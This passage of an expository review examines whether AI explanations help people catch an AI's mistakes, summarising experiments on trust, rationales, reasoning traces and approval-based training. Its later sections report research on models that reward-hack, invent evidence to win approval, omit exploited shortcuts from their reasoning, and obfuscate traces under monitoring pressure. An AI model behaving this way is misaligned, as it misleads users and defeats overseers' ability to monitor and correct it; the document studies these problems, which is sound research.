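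High average accuracy can also hide a group of cases in which the AI is much less accurate. Suppose a diagnostic AI is wrong about 30 of 1,000 patients, but 20 of those errors are among the 40 patients whose scans came from one machine. Its overall accuracy is 97%, high enough to make the rationale the better choice even when mistakes are weighted ten to one. But the AI is right about only half of the 40 patients, and for them the probabilities would be better even if all mistakes were weighted equally. An explanation that raises trust in every case would do the most harm to these patients.

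People may not notice such a cluster while it is happening. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an adviser's help over repeated conversations only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was correct only weeks later, if at all.

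Several outputs from the same system can make the problem worse by appearing to confirm one another. Mishra and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not its verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. Both verdicts came from one model, which could make the same mistake in each. Participants corrected 25.0% of the AI's errors when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, and 37.5% when the display hid the separate verdicts.

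## What experiments show about trust and accuracy

Several years before chatbots made prose explanations common, researchers were testing whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. These early experiments suggested that an explanation could make people feel better informed without making them better at catching errors.

### Results before language models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Every version of the model made the same predictions. Some participants saw only the predicted price, while others also saw how the model had calculated it from either two or eight facts about the apartment. People who saw the two-fact calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict next, but they didn't follow its predictions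 any more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at correcting the model when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment.

The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants and made them pay less attention to what was odd about the apartment. An unfaithful explanation can't be the reason they missed the mistakes, because they were looking at the model's real calculation.

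In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

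The study of 457 clinicians that Afroogh and colleagues cite is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. It tested AI advice with a systematic fault. The clinicians read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used.

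Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the explanations had no detectable effect. In the biased cases, they highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the disease, which an attentive clinician could have noticed.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. Complementary performance, in which people and AI together do better than either alone, remains rare. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a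 paper on parole decisions, calls it "elusive" and warns that researchers who look only at accuracy may overlook unfair results.

### Newer meta-analyses

Two recent meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, examine trust and accuracy separately. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly on systems other than language models. They found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The correlation is statistically significant but weak. Its square is 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

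This average can't show whether the added trust was justified, because the analysis does not separate trust in right outputs from trust in wrong ones. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation also can't establish the direction of influence, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

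Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at accuracy instead, pooling 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people who had no help, in a comparison with 4,589 participants. In a second comparison, with 7,706 participants, advice with an explanation produced a small gain over the same kind of advice without one.

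That small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias, due to weaknesses in their design or reporting, tended to find larger benefits. Haag had also expected the form of the explanation to matter, since people should do better with information that suits the task. But the effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

Haag's two comparisons imply that a company testing explained advice against no advice will usually find an improvement, but that most of it will come from the advice rather than the explanations. Haag measured only overall accuracy, not how many of the AI's errors people caught.

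### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues, whose puzzle experiment supplied the agreement and recovery rates used earlier, ran three studies. In the first, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles each. Every puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants picked the missing shape from a set of options. They gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a rationale written by a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the grid had influenced the AI. Participants could change their answer after each step.

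| | Before any help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation did not improve their accuracy further. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Both rises were statistically significant, which makes this the clearest case among recent experiments of an explanation that made people more confident without making them more accurate. But confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, and some of that may come from having more time to think, since the study had no group that took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation.

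In the second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. People with no help got 24.6% right. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5%, and adding a heatmap brought this to 55.0%. The figure was 57.0% with a rationale and 60.5% with probabilities, the latter about the same as the AI alone.

The recovery rates differed more, at 16.2% with a rationale and 37.5% with probabilities. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, that is 13 corrections out of 80 versus 30 out of 80. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .055, when the usual threshold is below .05).

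An appendix to the paper gives a further reason for caution. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in every group, the researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each kind of help. The rationales and their accompanying answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a different network. So the two groups were trying to catch different mistakes on different puzzles. If Claude's errors happened to fall on puzzles that people also find hard, recovery would have been low with any display.

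*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of the paper, made stronger claims. It said that rationales "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and that both probabilities and a policy called selective automation led to significantly better recovery. Selective automation accepts the AI's answer when the AI's top option leads the next one by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It reached 69.5% accuracy, higher than any group of participants. But the researchers had calculated its results afterwards from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, then entered them into the statistical tests as though they came from a sixth group.

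The revised version uses the policy only as a benchmark and leaves it out of the tests. It drops the claim that probabilities produced significantly better recovery than rationales, and it drops the word "paradox" from the title. The difference is still suggestive, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same puzzles in every group to test it.

The third study reversed the ranking. Eighty people answered ten LSAT questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. Some saw rationales written by ChatGPT-5, and others saw explanations based on a commercial LSAT guide.

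| Help with logic questions | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown a rationale were more accurate than people shown any of the other displays, and each difference was statistically significant. They were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, but no group answered the questions unaided, so it is unclear whether they did better than people would alone. The rationale also led in recovery, but the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so readers can't tell whether that lead was significant.

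Cohen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the form of the task. A reader has to turn a sentence about a puzzle back into shapes and positions, which takes effort. A logic question is already in words, so a rationale can break the argument into steps for the reader to check. The probabilities were also less informative on the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to its chosen answer whether or not it was right.

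The rationales may also have helped because ChatGPT-5 was told to briefly explain each of the four answer choices, and participants saw its output unedited. Someone who doubted the AI's answer could therefore read about the alternatives. A one-sided argument for the AI's choice might not have helped in the same way. The experiment can't separate these possible reasons, so it doesn't show that rationales work for verbal tasks in general.

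The two larger studies also do not support the first version's claim that trust ratings are a poor guide to performance. People gave the highest average trust rating to the probabilities on the puzzles (4.54 out of 5) and to the rationale on the logic questions (4.45). In both cases, the most trusted display was also the most accurate of those that people rated. However, the differences in trust were not significant, and only the first study, on confidence, directly supports the claim.

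### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested a wider range of the explanations that language models now offer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered half the problems wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

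Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with a different text, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two texts afterwards, so neither described how R1 had reached its answer.

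| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Acceptance rates calculated from the paper's table of precision and recall are slightly different but show the same pattern. With no explanation, people accepted about 53% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones. The rates were about 55% and 76% with traces, 58% and 75% with one-sided rationales, and 47% and 68% with arguments for and against.

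In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, adding a reasoning trace to the bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Adding a one-sided rationale raised acceptance of both, but of right answers more. These figures do not fit the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". If the differences are real, both kinds of explanation gave people some information about which answers were right, though neither reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

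The paper also presents arguments for and against an answer as the only kind of explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who saw these arguments judged 60.4% of answers correctly, almost the same as the 60.5% for people who saw full traces. Full traces helped people accept right answers. Arguments for and against did so to a smaller extent but also led people to accept fewer wrong answers, which makes them better for someone who wants to catch errors.

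The researchers compared the group that saw arguments for and against with every other group. It judged answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided rationale (p = .017). Its rate of accepting wrong answers did not differ significantly from that of the remaining groups, including the people who saw no explanation. Neither significant result would survive a common correction for four comparisons per outcome, which requires a p-value below .0125.

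The researchers report no test comparing traces or one-sided rationales with the answer alone, which would be needed to support the claim about persuasion. Support for that claim comes instead from a 2025 experiment that Palod and colleagues cite. In it, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

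In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided rationale had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said this of the reasoning trace in 56.5% of cases, although only the trace came from the model that produced the answer. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). They seem to have treated feeling that they understood the AI as a reason to agree with it.

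Showing people arguments for and against an answer also has drawbacks. The model had to argue both sides whether or not it had found a mistake. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the argument against the answer was only that someone might misapply a rule of symmetry or slip up when integrating by parts. Such doubts could unsettle a person who is right. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These groups were probably small, since the researchers had picked problems that were too hard for most participants. Among people who thought they could solve the problem given more time, those who saw both sides did better, judging the answer correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for those who saw only the answer.

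### Errors that a careful reader could have caught

In most of these experiments, participants could not easily have found the AI's mistake by reading the explanation. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed a Saarland University study so that participants could (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026). In the study, 218 people rated six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. They read each CV along with an algorithm's score for the applicant's suitability. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

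Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, an applicant's final grade and English lowered the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that the algorithm had scored the application wrongly.

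Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who did not, although the researchers had expected the charts to expose the bad scores. The charts made little difference to how people treated accurate scores. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but did not change how much people said they trusted it.

With or without charts, participants moved much further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, so they did notice a problem. The chart made them correct the inaccurate scores less. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed, and it covers only one kind of chart and errors in one direction. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may have made the algorithm look more trustworthy.

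Another 2026 experiment helps explain why such results vary. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people sort items by price with an AI's advice, and counted how often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and see it as more responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more mistakes.

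On this account, an explanation has two opposing effects on people, and the total effect depends on which is stronger in a given task. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was right. Their design supports only part of the account, because they assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility. Some other difference between participants could explain why trust and responsibility were linked to mistakes.

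Explanations also fail as warnings when people don't read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong option as proof of attention, and 87% of the people who received this check missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

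Spillner and colleagues first suspected that people had not taken the task seriously, but changed their minds after seeing the results. Across 283 participants, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's own 73%. People who answered quickly did no worse than those who took their time. Some participants saw suggestions without any explanation, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations helped.

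The hidden check also appeared in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who received it had already chosen the right answer and then seen the AI agree, so they had little reason to read on. Throughout the study, people spent roughly half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with their first. That is a sensible way to save effort, but when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only remaining sign of it, and the person has little reason to read it.

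### What holds across tasks

The most consistent finding is that explanations add little to the average accuracy of people who already have the AI's advice. In addition to the meta-analyses, Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of results in which 1,423 people received explained advice. In one dataset, published in 2024, explained advice did no better than advice alone. The method described earlier, in which a second person settles disagreements between an independent human and an AI, was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

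Individuals can outperform the AI, but explanations don't seem to be the reason. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, and lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade.

Whether an explanation helps depends heavily on the task, especially on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the mood of a review, and explanations hardly helped.

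A likely reason is that most people can tell whether a review is positive, so they learn nothing new from seeing the words "terrible service" highlighted. But unaided people spot fake reviews only 51.1% of the time, according to Berger and colleagues, which is barely better than chance. They have a lot to learn from an explanation, but also little to lose by just following a better-informed AI's suggestions. Improved accuracy on such a task is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at catching the AI's errors.

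The evidence is mixed on whether explanations make people miss more errors. People missed more when they saw the calculations behind apartment prices or bar charts about job applicants. Highlighted X-rays made no detectable difference to clinicians, and reasoning traces did not change how often people accepted wrong exam answers. On the logic questions, people who saw rationales corrected more errors than any other group. These results suggest that explanations seldom eliminate overreliance, but not that they generally cause it. Even with the best display for logic questions, people missed more than half of the AI's errors, and people who saw arguments for and against still accepted 46.9% of wrong exam answers.

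Both of those displays showed people why the AI's answer might be wrong or another answer right, whereas a one-sided rationale supports only the AI's answer. Neither experiment isolated this feature, so its effect is still a guess, but it would explain why people can catch more mistakes with one text than with another that looks equally helpful.

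## What happens when explanations are chosen for approval

Testing which of two explanations helps readers catch more mistakes requires an experiment with known errors, but a short questionnaire is enough to find out which one they like. A designer may therefore write several versions of an explanation and keep the one people rate highest. Developers of language models automate much the same process when they train a model to write text that people approve of.

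Both methods keep whatever raises ratings. Some of what they keep will be useful, such as a clearer statement of the evidence, but a confident tone or tidy headings can also raise ratings and may not help readers judge whether the answer is right. As Herman warned, an explanation can mislead readers even if nobody intends it to.

How much harm it does depends on how ratings are related to information. Suppose an explanation's rating is the sum of two parts:

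$$R = I + S$$

Here $I$ is what the explanation earns by helping readers judge the answer, and $S$ is what it earns in any other way. If the two parts vary independently and follow bell curves, then an explanation rated one point above average owes this much of the point to $I$, on average:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I) + \mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The variance, Var, measures how much each part differs from one explanation to another. If $S$ has three times the variance of $I$, only a quarter of the point comes from better information. Choosing by ratings then still makes explanations more informative, but slowly. If the two parts are strongly negatively correlated, however, for instance because readers dislike explanations that draw attention to an AI's faults, the best-rated explanation may be less informative than an average one.

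### Favourite formats and planted errors

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared the reasoning formats people preferred with those in which they found errors. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and the researchers displayed its reasoning in six formats. They used only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, so nobody could prefer a format for giving better answers. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces.

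Fifty people recruited in university classes searched traces for errors, rated the formats and chose a favourite. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a trace that had none.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
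| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| General template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |

A designer who followed the vote would choose the plan format, in which people located far fewer errors than in plain reasoning. But the vote was close, with 13 people choosing the plan format and 11 choosing plain reasoning. In the other ratings, plain reasoning scored highest for ease of understanding and for how far people would rely on it, so a designer who used either of those would have picked the format that worked best.

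The plan format had the second-highest reliance rating but the second-lowest share of errors located. So the ratings identified the best format but did not reliably rank the others.

Lim and colleagues also report that people most often named the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation, although it produced the most false alarms. But people did locate 90.5% of the planted errors in this format, so they were mostly right about its strengths.

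These percentages come from few judgments, because each person saw each format only once while searching for errors. The false alarm rates amount to about five mistakes in 26 traces for the plan format and two for plain reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors, about nine misses in 21 traces compared with one in 22, is less likely to be.

The researchers also planted errors unevenly. In the factual questions, they put errors only into the template format and the series of smaller questions, so the results for these two formats partly reflect a different kind of task. This doesn't affect the comparison between plans and plain reasoning, which had errors in the same arithmetic and logic problems. The results for all six formats are limited because each person saw the same problem in every format and could check a faulty trace against a sound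 one, which ordinary users can rarely do.

The plan format may be popular partly because headings make reasoning look organised without showing which steps matter. The clearest example of this is the template format. It had the highest share of responses identifying a point where the reasoning changed direction (64%), but people agreed least about which step led to the answer, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

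### Helpful highlighting and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found signs of a sharper conflict. They asked 136 people to judge eight answers to questions about short passages of text. Half the answers were wrong, though the participants didn't know the proportion. Different groups saw different explanations, including saliency maps, which are feature attributions shown as highlighted words. Some of the maps came from two methods for analysing the model, and others came from people asked to highlight the words that justified an answer. The researchers told all the participants that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations.

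One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer in the passage is "Khagan", but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The saliency map highlighted "posthumously declared", which comes just before the mention of the dynasty. Those words seem to match the question, so a reader could take the highlighting as support for the wrong answer.

Participants found human highlighting more helpful than machine highlighting. However, people who trusted the AI more, were more satisfied with the explanations or found them more helpful tended to judge fewer answers correctly. Integrated gradients, one of the two machine methods, was rated lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who used it judged the most answers correctly. Two groups without explanations also did better than the groups that saw human highlighting, the other machine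 method or explanations by ChatGPT. None of these differences in performance between formats was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that more helpful-looking highlighting caused more mistakes.

The correlation between trust and poor performance has at least two other possible explanations. The AI was right only half the time, so people gained nothing by trusting it without checking. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the most trusting people might have had the best scores. Participants also rated their trust and satisfaction after judging all the answers, so those who had noticed several wrong answers had good reason to give low ratings.

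If the second possibility is correct, participants sensibly lowered their ratings after catching errors, but a designer who keeps the most trusted explanation may discard the one that exposed the most errors. In the formula above, $I$ and $S$ would then have opposing effects.

Participants still rated explanations of right answers as more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of wrong ones. They also trusted short extracts from the passage more than ChatGPT's explanations. A designer who knows which answers are right can therefore compare the ratings for right and wrong answers to see whether explanations help people tell them apart, which a single average over all the answers would not show.

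Pafla and colleagues also adapted their explanations to suit people in a small way. Before showing participants the machine highlighting, they cut it to the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people highlight, hoping to make it look more human. The shorter version was easier to read but left out other words that had influenced the model.

### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* suggests that choosing explanations by approval need not produce pushy ones, even if it favours persuasion. In this experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Others also saw a rationale that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

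The researchers had preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more often, lower their accuracy, and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy. The results supported none of the three. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, and there was no sign that the rationales changed how well confidence matched accuracy.

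People followed the AI most often when they saw a neutral rationale, significantly more often than when they saw only the prediction. The increase with a persuasive rationale fell just short of significance. An extremely persuasive rationale had less effect and made people slower to decide. The researchers suggest that people did not find the most extreme rationales convincing.

In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the neutral rationales also led people to follow the AI more often when it was wrong, and these cases accounted for much of the extra reliance. People still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was smaller with explanations than without them. That would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate.

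A company that chose explanations by how often people followed them would therefore have kept the neutral ones. Removing exaggerated language would not have solved the problem, because the neutral text had none. However, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice that strong claims were often wrong. Users who rarely get such feedback might be easier to persuade.

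An explanation's omissions may matter more than its tone. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested explanations of a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. The misleading explanations closely matched the model's decisions but cited correlated features instead of race and gender. People with legal training were more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations.

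Lakkaraju and Bastani built their misleading explanations deliberately, but a company could produce similar ones by accident. Suppose reviewers give low ratings to any explanation that mentions race. The company can fix the model, or it can keep generating explanations until it finds one that doesn't mention race. If it measures only the ratings, the two solutions look equally good. Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones.

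### Training a model on approval

A designer can compare only a handful of explanations by hand. Training can apply the same pressure to millions of pieces of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. In a common version, it gives each answer a score $r$, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

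$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If people choose the more confident of two equally informative explanations 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score the confident one about one point higher. Developers then train the language model to write higher-scoring text, so its explanations become more confident. The scores depend only on which explanations people prefer, so a preference based on tone affects them in the same way as one based on good evidence.

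In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to find. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long text, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong outputs that people accepted by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

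Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selected or invented evidence, which someone with only a few minutes may not check. Approval rose in the experiment without any improvement in the work, a result that the studies of highlighting and persuasive wording could only suggest. The experiment used small models and raters with little time, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems, whose developers also use other kinds of reward.

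A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats fabricated reasoning as a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It compares such reasoning to a "defense attorney" that builds a plausible case for a conclusion the model has already reached by a shortcut. According to the survey, rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the answer does not reliably prevent this, because a model can learn to write steps that only look logical.

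Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. For example, a developer could use it to find out whether a model came to use more confident wording because it was rewarded for accuracy or for pleasing people.

### Pressure on reasoning traces

On tasks where a computer can check the answer, developers can reward a model for being correct instead of for winning human approval, so persuasiveness doesn't affect the reward. But this reward doesn't require the model's reasoning trace to faithfully show how it reached the answer.

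For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions, then looked at cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Readers of those traces would usually have seen an ordinary-looking argument for the answer.

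*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach right answers to science questions by shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits. It conjectures that training encourages this because the reward for a right answer is the same whether the model derived it or searched for it. The paper proposes that developers penalise shortcuts as well as wrong answers. This could work if developers can reliably observe how a model reached its answer, but its reasoning trace may not show this.

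In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and its model was not part of any product. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

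During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording of the traces would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

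In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But the comparison covers only two runs, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be with another model or penalty.

The mechanism is the same as when a company rejects explanations that mention race. A judge scores a text, and training keeps whatever scores well. The score can improve because the conduct described in the text has improved, or because the text no longer mentions that conduct, which is often the easier change.

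The penalty in Google's run differs from human approval in three ways, however. It was meant to discourage misconduct, not to make users feel confident, so a safety aim does not prevent the problem. It removed unwelcome information from the text, while approval can also reward attractive content that has nothing to do with the answer. Finally, because an answer can depend on a reasoning trace, pressure on the trace might change what a model does as well as what it writes, whereas pressure on a rationale written afterwards changes only the explanation.

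The loss matters because even incomplete traces help people find faults. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch reward hacking far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in a trace. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

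Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy makes training less likely to remove admissions of shortcuts. Developers who still want to discourage shortcuts must then recognise them in the solutions, as Google did when it counted those that the reasoning did not mention.

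## The argument that explanations help only when they allow checking

People can approve of an explanation that doesn't help them tell a right answer from a wrong one. Fok and Weld, whose essay *In Search of Verifiability* became a journal article in 2024, argue that when a person makes a decision on an AI's advice, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct, not how the AI reached it.

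The theory covers only advice on individual decisions. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can also help people debug or audit a model, and they expect those uses to need other kinds of explanation. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation that only persuades people to follow a more accurate AI cannot achieve this, because they can at best match the AI by following it.

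### Mazes and certificates

The main example is a maze. An AI says whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person makes the final decision. If the AI says only "yes", the person can either accept the answer or search the maze themselves. Either way, the decision is only as accurate as one of them would be alone, so they gain nothing from working together. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, accept the answer if it doesn't, and search the maze only if it does.

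Suppose the AI draws a valid route in 80 of 100 mazes, and a person working alone solves 85% of mazes. Suppose also that the person never misreads a drawn route, and that the mazes the AI fails are no harder than the others. The person accepts the 80 valid routes and solves 17 of the other 20 mazes, for a total of 97. If checking a drawn route takes ten seconds and searching a maze takes two minutes, the work takes about 57 minutes instead of 200. The person is faster and more accurate with the AI's help, even though the AI is less accurate than they are.

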